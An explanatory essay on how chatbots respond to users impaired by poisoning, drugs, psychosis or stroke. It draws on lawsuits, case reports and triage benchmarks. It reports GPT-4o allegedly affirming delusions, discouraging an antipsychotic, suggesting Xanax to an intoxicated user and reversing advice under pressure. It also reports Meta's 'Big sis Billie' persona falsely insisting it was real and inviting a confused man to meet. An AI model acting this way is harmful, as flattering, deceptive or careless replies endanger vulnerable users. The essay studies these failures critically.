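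The second chance is hypothetical, since there is no evidence that he discussed his symptoms with ChatGPT. Some weeks later, he might have mentioned thirst, bad sleep and suspicion of a neighbour. Diabetes is a far more common cause of thirst than bromide, and an overactive thyroid or a stimulant can cause both sleeplessness and suspicion. An assistant could ask whether he had started, stopped or changed anything in the past few months, without having to decide between these causes.

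The man told the emergency staff that he took no medicines or supplements, presumably because he thought of sodium bromide as salt. An assistant that asked about medicines would probably have got the same answer. Asking about food, drink and anything he had bought online might have worked better.

Memory across conversations could have made the question almost unnecessary. Suppose one in a million people who report those three problems has bromide poisoning, and one in ten people who ask how to replace the chloride in their diet goes on to eat bromide for weeks. If these guesses are right, the same complaint would be at least 100,000 times more likely to indicate bromide poisoning coming from someone who had asked about replacing chloride. But memory features usually keep only selected details, and this one might have saved "avoids salt" without mentioning bromide. The assistant would also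 have had to look up a note about cooking when the user was talking about his neighbour.

### The search for a bodily cause

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually with hallucinations or delusions (fixed false beliefs). When it first appears, doctors are supposed to look for a bodily cause before settling on a psychiatric one, because some bodily causes are dangerous and many are treatable. *Steroid-Responsive Encephalopathy Associated With Autoimmune Thyroiditis Presenting As Acute Psychosis* describes such a search. The doctors checked the patient's blood count, salts, liver and kidneys, scanned the brain and tested the urine for drugs. They point out that a clean drug test, which the bromide patient also had, cannot exclude a substance that the test does not cover.

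Other patients received a psychiatric label first. In *Autoimmune Psychosis Exists*, doctors in Beirut thought a confused 25-year-old with slurred speech had "brief psychotic disorder" and put him on a psychiatric ward. He got worse over six days, and his immune system turned out to be attacking his brain. *Stiff-person syndrome with concurrent Graves disease* describes a 34-year-old woman who went to a psychiatric facility with new paranoia. Three weeks later, emergency doctors found that she had a severely overactive thyroid. She had also lost 15 pounds. She had a history of cannabis use, so the thyroid may not explain all her symptoms.

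Doctors publish such cases because they are surprising, so they can't be used to estimate how often new psychosis has a physical cause. But they show that "talk to a therapist" can be the wrong advice. If a user describes a strange new belief and also reports physical symptoms, an assistant should suggest a same-day medical examination.

### Stimulants, lost sleep and chatbots

Journalists have described many people who became delusional while talking to a chatbot, and they often call this "AI psychosis". Doctors' reports of such cases tend to mention drugs, lost sleep or both.

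Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) treated a 26-year-old medical professional who took a prescription stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit", she stayed up another night using GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, to look for a digital version of her dead brother. The chatbot warned that it could not replace him but also told her "You're not crazy". She was admitted to a psychiatric hospital hours later, and antipsychotic drugs cleared her delusion. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. Three months later she lost sleep while travelling and became delusional again, this time largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. The relapse suggests the stimulant and the lost sleep mattered at least as much as the chatbot, although stopping the antipsychotic could also explain it.

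*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. He slept about five hours over the next six nights and came to believe that his brain had been perfected. In the transcript of his conversation with GPT-4o, which Shah and Morrin obtained, the chatbot told him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also praised his "billion-pound brain" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that the hospital had prescribed. He refused the antipsychotic at first, citing the chatbot's advice. Shah and Morrin still consider the recreational drugs the more likely cause of his illness.

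When he asked what mania was, GPT-4o answered that it "usually comes with a loss of insight" and that he, by contrast, was checking in and wanting care. This is bad reasoning. Most of the recovered delirium patients described earlier remembered feeling confused, and a person who asks whether they are manic has given some evidence that they are.

Two other cases are harder to interpret. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old who used cannabis and anabolic steroids, slept very little because he was working long hours with AI, and came to believe that unseen forces were targeting him for that work. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. She arrived at hospital after a week without sleep, with a slight fever and confusion that came and went, which sounds a lot like delirium. Doctors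 searched extensively for a physical disease and found none, though she probably had a virus and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. They eventually diagnosed bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania and depression.

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists substance use and disturbed sleep among the common factors in 35 publications. Some of those publications are opinion pieces or reviews rather than case reports, so they don't provide a reliable rate for either factor.

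Unlike most of these causes, lost sleep is something an assistant with access to the clock may be able to detect. Somebody who sends messages through two nights in a row has not slept much. The assistant may also be part of the cause, since it never ends a conversation because it is tired. Suggesting that the user stop and sleep would therefore help in a way that few of its other remarks could.

### A user who told ChatGPT he might be delusional

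In July 2026 Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over conversations with GPT-4o in early 2025. No court has tested the allegations in the complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, and his lawyers chose which messages to quote. According to the complaint, he suffered a traumatic brain injury in 2013, was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024, and told ChatGPT about the diagnosis and his medication.

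According to the complaint, Lines told the chatbot on 1 March 2025 that he believed he was the "son of man" but could not really bring himself to believe it. Later in the conversation, he wrote that he was worried he was "just in a crazy delusion". GPT-4o allegedly replied that he was describing a spiritual awakening, possibly a divine calling, and that "doubt is part of the journey". Over the following weeks, the complaint says, he lost sleep and withdrew from his family, while the chatbot spoke as Jesus and assured him that he was not delusional. He attempted suicide at the end of March and survived after almost two weeks in hospital.

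OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support (Deccan Chronicle's *California Man With Bipolar Disorder Says ChatGPT Fueled Delusions*). The company had retired GPT-4o that February.

If the quotations are accurate, the problem was about as easy to detect as it could be. Lines had named it himself, and the complaint says that ChatGPT's memory feature was on and held his medical history, so the assistant did not need to infer anything from his spelling or timing. It only needed to treat his doubt as a reason for him to call his doctor, but it allegedly explained the doubt away.

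### How models respond to delusional statements

Shen, Hamati and colleagues have since tested how three versions of ChatGPT respond to messages like these. They wrote 79 messages that reflected symptoms of psychosis and 79 similar messages that did not, and sent each one to all three versions. Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* that clinicians rated the 474 replies without knowing which version had written them. The odds of a worse rating were almost 26 times higher for the messages that reflected psychosis with the free version, and about 8 times higher with the paid version of GPT-5.

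These are odds ratios, which exaggerate differences in probability when the outcome is common. If 4% of the replies to ordinary messages fell short, odds 26 times higher would mean that 52% of the replies to psychotic messages did, which is 13 times as many. That is still a very poor result, and Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* quotes the researchers' view that the rate would be "unacceptable in a clinical or public health context".

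Each of those tests used a single message, but delusions tend to develop over long conversations. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) wrote one side of a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5, playing a lonely man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. They then gave five models none, some or all of this history, followed by the same worrying messages. Raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk (such as accepting the delusion or adding to it) and for safety (such as questioning it or suggesting help).

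| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The conversation history raised GPT-4o's risk score from 0.77 to 2.12 but made the two best models safer. GPT-5.2 tended to read a single odd message as philosophy or metaphor, but after 50 turns it treated the user's earlier remarks as signs of illness. The tests used only one invented user and usually one reply each, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the two groups is large.

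Results from real conversations are worse. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Every model encouraged delusions less often than the chatbots in the original transcripts had, but all still did so sometimes. Some of that improvement arose because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, so even GPT-4o, which had produced most of the originals, did better on a second try. Models also did worse with longer histories. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases, rising to 41.1% with another 350 messages of history (*DelusionEval*'s abstract). Newer models did not do better on every measure.

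A distress detector would not solve this. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested how models responded to the same thoughts of self-harm expressed in ordinary and in delusional terms. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded safely to both, while several small open models offered help in the ordinary version but treated the delusional one as meaningful. When the wording was delusional, telling the models to assess distress first made no difference, but telling them to look for delusions, with guidance on how to respond, helped.

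None of these tests gives separate credit for asking about drugs, sleep, food or fever. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an earlier benchmark, counts any clear attempt to send the user to professional, medical, psychological or social support as a safety intervention. An assistant that advised the bromide patient to see a therapist would have scored full marks on that measure, even if he kept using bromide in place of salt.

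### Taking the fear seriously

A good reply to a frightened person can accept the fear and the symptoms as real without agreeing about the cause. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* describes psychological treatment as a balance of support and gentle confrontation, and says clinicians should not collude with delusions. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) turns similar ideas into scoring rules. A reply fails if it endorses the delusion, diagnoses the user, or calls their beliefs a symptom, but saying "you sound scared" is fine.

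Researchers do not fully agree on how blunt an assistant should be. In the test by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-5.2 told a user who feared his own reflection that such experiences are a known symptom of dissociation, severe anxiety or "psychotic-like perception". The reply counted towards its safety score but would break the rule against calling beliefs symptoms. Nicholls and colleagues also worry that a model which suddenly starts calling a shared story a metaphor may seem to gaslight the user.

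Playing along with a delusion to protect someone is unreliable. Gemini 3 Pro urged the simulated man to keep taking his medication because it would help him record glitches in the simulation. Similar advice to the bromide patient would have been to drink only sealed bottled water so that his neighbour could not tamper with it, which would have made him feel understood but left him eating bromide.

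An assistant could instead have told him that it must be frightening to think somebody is poisoning him, that it could not tell whether anybody was, and that he needed to see a doctor that day about his thirst, unsteadiness and sleeplessness either way. It could have suggested phoning a poison control centre and taking the doctor a list, or samples, of everything he ate and drank. He could have done all this while still blaming his neighbour. The list would have been more useful than asking for "a poison test", because the standard drug test missed bromide and a clean result might have reassured everyone.

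### When the complaint is true

The same advice would have worked if the neighbour really had been poisoning him. That matters because some strange accusations are true, and an assistant usually cannot check them. The control messages in Shen and colleagues' study contained nothing that sounded psychotic, so they cannot show how ChatGPT treats a true story that sounds like a delusion.

Such stories could easily outnumber the delusions. Suppose 10,000 users complain that somebody is secretly harming or watching them, and 1% of them are psychotic. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% would flag 80 people with psychosis and 990 without. Some of those 990 would simply be mistaken, but others would have a partner who tracks their phone or a landlord who enters their home without permission.

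If an assistant mistakes a real complaint for a symptom, the user may put off going to the police, throw away evidence or stop telling anyone. Someone whose abuser already insists that they are imagining things would hear the same from the assistant. Memory can prolong the mistake, because a stored note about "possible paranoia" would make the assistant more likely to doubt the next complaint. A true psychiatric diagnosis carries a similar risk, since an assistant may attribute a real problem, such as a bad neighbour or a leaking boiler, to the user's bipolar disorder.

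An assistant can reduce this risk if, before suggesting an explanation, it asks what happened and when, who else saw it, and what would show whether it was true. Someone with a real grievance needs those answers for the police or a lawyer, while someone who is ill may notice that the answers do not fit, or may mention in passing a new pill, a sleepless week or an unusual kind of salt.

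## Sam Nelson's last conversation with ChatGPT

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced, knew he had taken drugs and was discussing them with ChatGPT, unlike the man who ate bromide without knowing it was a poison. Nelson died on 31 May 2025 after taking alcohol, Xanax (a sedative prescribed for anxiety) and kratom (a herbal supplement with opioid-like effects). Gizmodo describes a toxicology finding that the mixture probably stopped his breathing. Neither he nor ChatGPT seems to have identified that danger in time.

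Sam Nelson's mother, Leila Turner-Scott, and her husband, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 12 May 2026. PPC Land (2026) summarises their 57-page complaint, which reproduces parts of Nelson's chats from April 2023 to the morning he died. The family's lawyers chose those parts, and no court appears to have tested the allegations.

### What the parents allege

In January 2024 Nelson began asking ChatGPT whether he could safely combine various drugs, and in April it still refused to answer. OpenAI released GPT-4o that May, and his parents allege that it answered such questions in more and more detail. In June, ChatGPT's memory feature stored a note that he had a "severe" substance use disorder. Shortly before his death he was sending about 1,400 messages a month.

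In the early hours of 31 May, after drinking and taking a large amount of kratom, Nelson told ChatGPT that he felt sick and asked whether Xanax would help. Futurism's *Not a Doctor* reports that ChatGPT said the combination could be risky but suggested a dose anyway, allegedly calling this one of his "best moves right now". His parents allege that he showed signs of getting worse, including blurred vision and hiccups. ChatGPT urged him to go to a "dark, quiet room", never suggested medical help, and offered to "troubleshoot further" if he still felt sick in an hour. His mother found him in bed that afternoon with blue lips.

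Earlier in the same conversation, ChatGPT had written that mixing sedatives to the point of nodding off is "how people stop breathing". This is hard to reconcile with a lawyer's statement in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that Nelson did not get even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal. A fairer criticism is probably that ChatGPT described the danger in general terms and then advised him as though it did not apply to him.

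OpenAI called the death "a heartbreaking situation" and said its thoughts were with the family (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). Tech Justice Law lists the case as active and shows no update since the filing. California's Judicial Council has grouped several lawsuits over GPT-4o before one San Francisco court (Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*), and this case would be an obvious candidate to join them. In September 2026, Turner-Scott asked the US Congress who is responsible when a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice (CINA Radio's *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen*, 2026).

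Two other lawsuits make related claims. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Scott Winters alleges that GPT-4o discouraged him from going to the hospital while he was developing blood clots in both lungs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive.

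### How much the signs revealed

Alcohol and Xanax both slow the brain, including the part that drives breathing, and kratom can add to the effect. As breathing becomes shallow, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood and makes the person sleepier. Most people feel sick or tired, as they would expect to after a night of drinking, and don't recognize a breathing problem.

Nausea is the least specific of the alleged signs, because alcohol and kratom can each cause it and most people who feel sick after drinking are in no danger. Blurred vision is slightly stronger evidence because it suggests that the drugs are affecting the brain, but it is common in drunk people and does not specifically indicate a breathing problem. The parents treat the hiccups as a possible sign of shallow breathing. They may be right, but drinking also commonly causes hiccups, and a doctor who heard only about hiccups would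 have little reason to worry. The stored note about substance use was about a year old, so it did not distinguish this night from earlier nights when he was fine. It did make it more likely that he had taken, or would take, more than he said.

What Nelson had taken was much stronger evidence of danger than his symptoms were. Suppose one in 500 people who report such a mixture would die of it without help, and each of his three symptoms is twice as common among them as among the rest. Together, the symptoms would raise the risk of death from 0.2% to about 1.6%. For someone who had taken nothing, they would raise a one-in-a-million risk to eight in a million. These figures are guesses, and the symptoms tend to occur together, so the true increase is probably smaller. But even a 0.2% risk of death is high enough to justify asking a user to wake somebody up. If Nelson had not mentioned the alcohol,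 ChatGPT could have asked what else he had taken.

It is also unclear how far his breathing had failed while he was still typing. The worst probably came after he fell asleep. If so, his messages may have shown little sign of it, and ChatGPT would have had to foresee the danger. The clearest signs of an overdose are slow or snoring breaths, blue lips and a person who won't wake, and a sleeping user cannot report any of them. That makes the alleged advice about a dark, quiet room especially bad, because it would have sent him away from anyone who might have noticed. He needed to hear that this was an emergency and that he should call an ambulance and stay with another person until it came.

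### Why a mild warning fails

A warning works only if the person remembers it, takes it seriously and can act on it, and alcohol and sedatives interfere with all three. Both can stop people from forming new memories, so a user may not remember a warning from half an hour earlier even though it is still on the screen. Xanax also relieves anxiety, and anxiety is a large part of why people act on warnings. Nelson wanted to stop feeling sick. When a reply says "this could be risky" but also offers a remedy, someone in that state will find it much easier to try the remedy than to worry about the risk.

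Even a cautious reply can be hard to use. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives the example of a user who told ChatGPT-5.5 "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The reply told the user to sit or lie down, listed more than a dozen symptoms that would call for an ambulance, went through common causes and only then asked questions. The medical content was reasonable, but the questions mattered most at that point, and Hua and colleagues observe that someone who is actually dizzy would struggle to find them. The captain of Kalitta 66, who could follow an order to descend but could not weigh his options, would have struggled to use a reply like this.

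### Why GPT-4o did not escalate

The parents blame several features of GPT-4o's design, including its memory. The note shows that the system had recorded a serious drug problem a year earlier, and the parents allege that the model used the note to personalise drug advice when it should have referred Sam to professional help. Only OpenAI could establish whether the note affected the last replies. In tests by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-4o became riskier with a longer history, so it is at least plausible that it handled such information badly.

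According to the complaint, another cause was that GPT-4o quickly reversed its advice when Nelson expressed even mild displeasure. The parents quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote this about an update that it withdrew in April 2025, a month before Nelson died, so it is weaker evidence about the version he was using. Reversing advice under pressure is especially dangerous when the user is intoxicated, because an objection to a warning may reflect the effect of the drugs rather than a good reason to change the advice.

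The complaint also cites the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI has since revised it, but at the time it told the model to "inform - not influence" on topics such as drug use and to avoid sounding "judgmental" or "preachy". There is a decent case for this guidance, because a student who is going to take drugs anyway is safer with accurate information and may stop mentioning what he has taken if he gets a lecture. But telling someone that he may stop breathing and needs an ambulance is also informing him, and recommending another sedative as one of his "best moves" went well beyond that. If the quotations are accurate, GPT-4o was not following the guidance that the parents object to.

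The parents also claim that GPT-4o had a "compressed" context window, so it could consider only a limited stretch of recent conversation and lost old refusals and warnings. This could explain a drift in its answers over months. It explains the last night less well, because the remark about how people stop breathing came in the same conversation as the advice to take Xanax. The parents also allege that OpenAI cut the model's safety testing to about a week and designed it to prolong conversations.

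A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o was bad at triage, which means judging how urgently somebody needs care. Newer models make similar mistakes in new conversations, where they have no memory of the user and nobody is arguing with them.

### More than half of the emergencies

The complaint cites a test of ChatGPT Health, a service for medical questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026 and said was meant "to support, not replace, medical care". The service used a newer model than the one Nelson had used. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues ran the test at Mount Sinai in New York and reported it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

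They wrote two versions of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They sent each of the 60 versions to ChatGPT Health 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether something made it hard to get care, and whether the message included misleading reassurance or alarm, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious. In each of the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had decided the correct answers beforehand.

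Where there was a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency, with 93.0% of responses correct for patients who needed a doctor within weeks and 76.9% for those who needed one within two days. It did badly on the most and least urgent cases. It under-triaged 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%), telling people who should have gone to hospital at once to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged 83 of 128 responses to people who could have stayed at home (64.8%), mostly by advising a routine appointment and never by sending them to the emergency department.

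The emergency figure comes from only four vignettes about two conditions. Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic, accounted for the other five. In a separate test of stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery, ChatGPT Health did not under-triage in any of 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would give a rate of 17% (33 of 192), so the figure depends heavily on which emergencies are included. These systems easily recognize textbook strokes, at least when somebody describes the symptoms.

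The reasoning in the asthma cases is more worrying for a case like Nelson's. ChatGPT Health correctly identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but discounted it partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". An assistant could make the same mistake with anyone whose messages still make sense. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the system recognises classic emergencies but performs poorly when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress. Sedatives in the bloodstream pose the same kind of danger.

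Reassurance could also sway the advice. In borderline cases, misleading comments raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, although nearly all remained within what the physicians considered acceptable. People who lack insight may offer such reassurance themselves. The safeguard for suicidal users was inconsistent too. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old wrote of having thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same message included normal blood tests.

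### The dispute over the format

Much of the published criticism concerns the instruction to pick one of four letters without asking questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave an asthma case of their own to five models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended it 4 times with letters and 25 times in its own words, and the two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

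They then ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, and this time free text did not help. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt, 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a letter. In every free-text miss, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, often with instructions to go to hospital if some condition was met. The judges scored this advice as the 24–48 hour option. A physician who audited a sample of the answers rated most of them safe and disagreed with some of the official answers, including the one for asthma.

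The critics make a good case that the 51.6% is not a stable property of these models, although they did not test ChatGPT Health itself. About 60% of the free-text answers in their test made escalation depend on something the patient had to check or report, such as a glucose reading or whether the tightness came back. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reasonably point out that triage is a conversation and that clinicians do it this way too. But "go to hospital if you get worse" leaves the last judgment to the patient. A plan that a physician would call safe can therefore fail someone who is losing the ability to judge, because he may decide that he is fine or fall asleep before deciding anything.

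### Newer models and the cost of caution

*CARE-Bench* comes closer to an actual conversation. Hua and colleagues rebuilt 500 cases from real medical exchanges and revealed the facts in up to three steps. At each step, the model had to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a routine appointment or recommend urgent care. GPT-5.5 sorted the free-text answers into these four groups, and human reviewers mostly agreed with its choices. The results below come from the 269 steps held back for testing, where the models received no special instructions.

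| Model | Urgent cases missed | Other cases sent to urgent care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 2.8% |

Models that missed fewer urgent cases mostly raised more false alarms. There were only 51 urgent steps, so a difference of a few points means little. Some models also hit a length limit on their answers, which may have cut off advice that came late. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented reduced GPT-5.5's misses to 9.8% but left its false alarms at 16.5%.

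That many false alarms would be hard to tolerate. In the test, 19% of the steps were urgent. If only 1% of the medical questions that people ask an assistant are urgent, then out of 10,000 questions, GPT-5.5 would catch 84 of the 100 urgent ones and tell about 1,800 other people to seek urgent care, more than 20 for each correct alarm. Not all of them would go. In one study covered by the review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, 60% of the users who got needlessly urgent advice intended to follow it. The triage tools in that review rated between 2% and 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were, and between 8% and 29% as more urgent. No study reported serious harm from the tools.

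The same trade-off appears in psychiatry. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, and that those that missed the fewest were the most prone to over-triage. It also cites a result on the Mount Sinai vignettes for OpenEvidence, a medical AI service, which under-triaged 25% of the emergencies when given only symptoms and none when also given test results. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini both recognised all five emergencies, including a stroke and a case of sepsis, but sent a patient with a kidney infection to hospital unnecessarily.

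Asking a question first should reduce both kinds of error, but the models seldom asked one. When the correct response in *CARE-Bench* was to ask for more information, they did so 19.0% of the time, or 33.5% when given the short instruction. They usually recommended a routine appointment instead. Stronger models have come out since and may well ask more often.

### Nobody tests with an impaired user

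All of these tests give the model a patient who can explain what is wrong. The Mount Sinai vignettes list symptoms and history clearly, and half of them add laboratory results. Even the rewritten versions keep every fact. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that their patients cooperate, while real users leave out details, answer indirectly and misunderstand advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real users to get worse results than their vignettes did, because people under-report symptoms and misapply even correct advice. An intoxicated or delirious person would presumably do both more often, so the published error rates are probably too low for such users.

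Researchers have begun to simulate people with impaired thinking, but for other purposes. *Beyond Prompt* (2026) describes simulated patients who have trouble with memory, attention, processing speed, reasoning or social understanding. The researchers generated 500 dialogues between these patients and therapists, plus 100 with healthy patients, and judged how realistic and useful the simulations were. *LETGAMES* (2026) used GPT-4o to play people with cognitive impairment to test a cognitive training game. The simulated patients averaged 14.3 on one standard test of thinking, compared with 18.9 for simulated healthy people. Healthy volunteers with doctorates scored 14.5 when they played the same patients. This shows that the model acts impaired about as well as the volunteers do, but people who are actually impaired may behave differently.

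No published evaluation appears to simulate a user who becomes acutely impaired and test whether the assistant notices and responds. One could build on a proposal by Fraile Navarro and colleagues to write the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask questions before anyone scores its advice. Each case would need a lucid version and an impaired version with the same underlying facts. In the impaired version, the user might ignore the question, insist that he is fine, forget what the assistant told him two messages ago or stop replying. The test would also need sober users who sound odd, to count false alarms. It should score what the user would probably do, since a conditional plan that works for a lucid user may fail for an impaired one.

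Real conversations would make better material than invented ones. If users or their families agreed to share them, researchers could replay conversations that ended in an overdose, a diabetic low or a stroke, as Moore and colleagues did with conversations involving delusions.

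## A stroke survivor and Meta's companion chatbot

A chatbot can also endanger an impaired user without giving any medical advice. In August 2025 Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey. He had set out to visit "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona on Facebook Messenger that he took for a real woman. The Reuters article, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), drew on interviews with his family and on the chat transcripts, which they shared.

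Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017. He recovered physically, but his family says he never regained the focus to work in a professional kitchen or even cook at home. Apart from seeing his wife and children, he mostly socialised on Facebook, often staying up late to message friends in Thailand. In early 2025 he began having bouts of confusion and got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

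### What the chatbot told him

His whole conversation with the persona was about a thousand words long. A notice at the top said AI generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the persona's name in small type, near the blue tick Meta uses to mark authentic profiles.

His first message was the letter "T", apparently a slip, and his later messages were often garbled. He addressed the persona as his sister and said that he had had a stroke and was confused, but that he liked her. He never asked for a romance. When the chatbot said it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love", he suggested that they meet first. The chatbot proposed coming to New Jersey that weekend, and he offered to visit instead. He asked repeatedly whether she was real, and the chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked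 where she lived, the chatbot gave him a New York address and a door code.

He evidently had some doubt, because he kept asking whether the chatbot was real. His daughter, Julie, thinks he would probably not have gone if it hadn't claimed to be. She may well be right, although the "AI" label had not deterred him, and he might have forgotten a truthful answer.

### A day of trying to stop him

On the morning of 25 March, Linda found him packing. She told him he no longer knew anyone in New York, and suspected that somebody was luring him there to rob him. She put Julie on the phone, kept him busy with an errand and a chat with the neighbours, and finally hid his phone. In the early evening, his son called the police. Linda says the officers told her they could not stop him from leaving, but they persuaded him to carry a tracking tag.

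He set off for the station at 8.45 pm, jogging with a suitcase. About half an hour later he fell near a car park in New Brunswick and injured his head and neck. He was not breathing when the ambulance arrived, and he died on 28 March after three days on life support.

His family already knew that his thinking was impaired and that the trip was a bad idea, and they had most of a day to act. A perfect detector could not have given them more. But they could not correct his belief because they did not know where it came from. They found the messages the day after his fall, and Julie immediately recognised that "Billie" was an AI. The chatbot could have told him it was an AI when he asked, days or weeks earlier.

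### Meta's response and later changes

Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why its chatbots could claim to be real people. Reuters had seen the company's internal rules for chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages and did not restrict such claims or proposals to meet in person. After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role play with children but kept those that allowed it with adults. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Big sis Billie invited a Reuters reporter to a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

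The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* reports that Meta had not released a new version of the rules. *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the company paused teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built versions for them, but that adults kept theirs. The pause would therefore not have affected the stroke survivor, who was 76.

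The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) announced a letter to Meta and 12 other companies. In the letter, the Attorneys General (2025) listed Wongbandue's death first among the harms, quoted the "I'm REAL" message and made 16 demands. One demand was for warnings that stay visible on the screen where the user types, which would address the problem of the vanishing notice.

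### An old impairment and a newer change

Wongbandue's stroke had affected his thinking for almost eight years, so his impairment was mostly chronic. An assistant looking for a sudden change would have had little evidence to judge by, because it had no earlier conversations to compare and garbled messages may have been normal for him.

But he had told the chatbot about his stroke and confusion, so it hardly needed to detect anything. Michael Lines had similarly told ChatGPT that he might be deluded, and neither chatbot responded well to what it had been told.

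The bouts of confusion are harder to classify because Horwitz mentions no diagnosis. They may have been early dementia, but confusion that comes and goes can also be delirium or the result of a new stroke. Three months is far too long to wait if either of those is possible. An assistant that learns that a user has had a stroke and is confused should ask when the confusion started and whether anyone is with them. If it started that day, the user needs an ambulance.

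People can plan for a long-standing impairment, unlike a gas leak they don't know about. A relative can help the user adjust an assistant's settings on a good day, and those settings can stay in place.

### Being safe whoever the user is

The main alternative to detecting impairment is to behave in a way that is safe for everyone. For a companion chatbot, this could mean never claiming to be human, never inviting a user to meet it, and never accepting an invitation to meet. An assistant that can act on a user's behalf could ask the user to confirm large, irreversible actions, or delay them.

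A universal safeguard is in effect a detector that flags every user. Its sensitivity and false positive rate are both 100%, and its positive predictive value equals the base rate. It therefore makes sense only if it burdens unimpaired users very little.

A ban on claiming to be human easily passes that test. The people most likely to mind are those who enjoy role play with human characters. A chatbot can stay in character during a story and still answer truthfully when the user sincerely wants to know. It will sometimes misjudge whether a question is sincere, but an unnecessary "I'm an AI" only spoils a scene. The ban on meetings needs an exception for real appointments, since a clinic's booking assistant has to tell patients where to go.

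Companies may see the drawbacks of safety restrictions differently. Two people told Reuters that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded managers because safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

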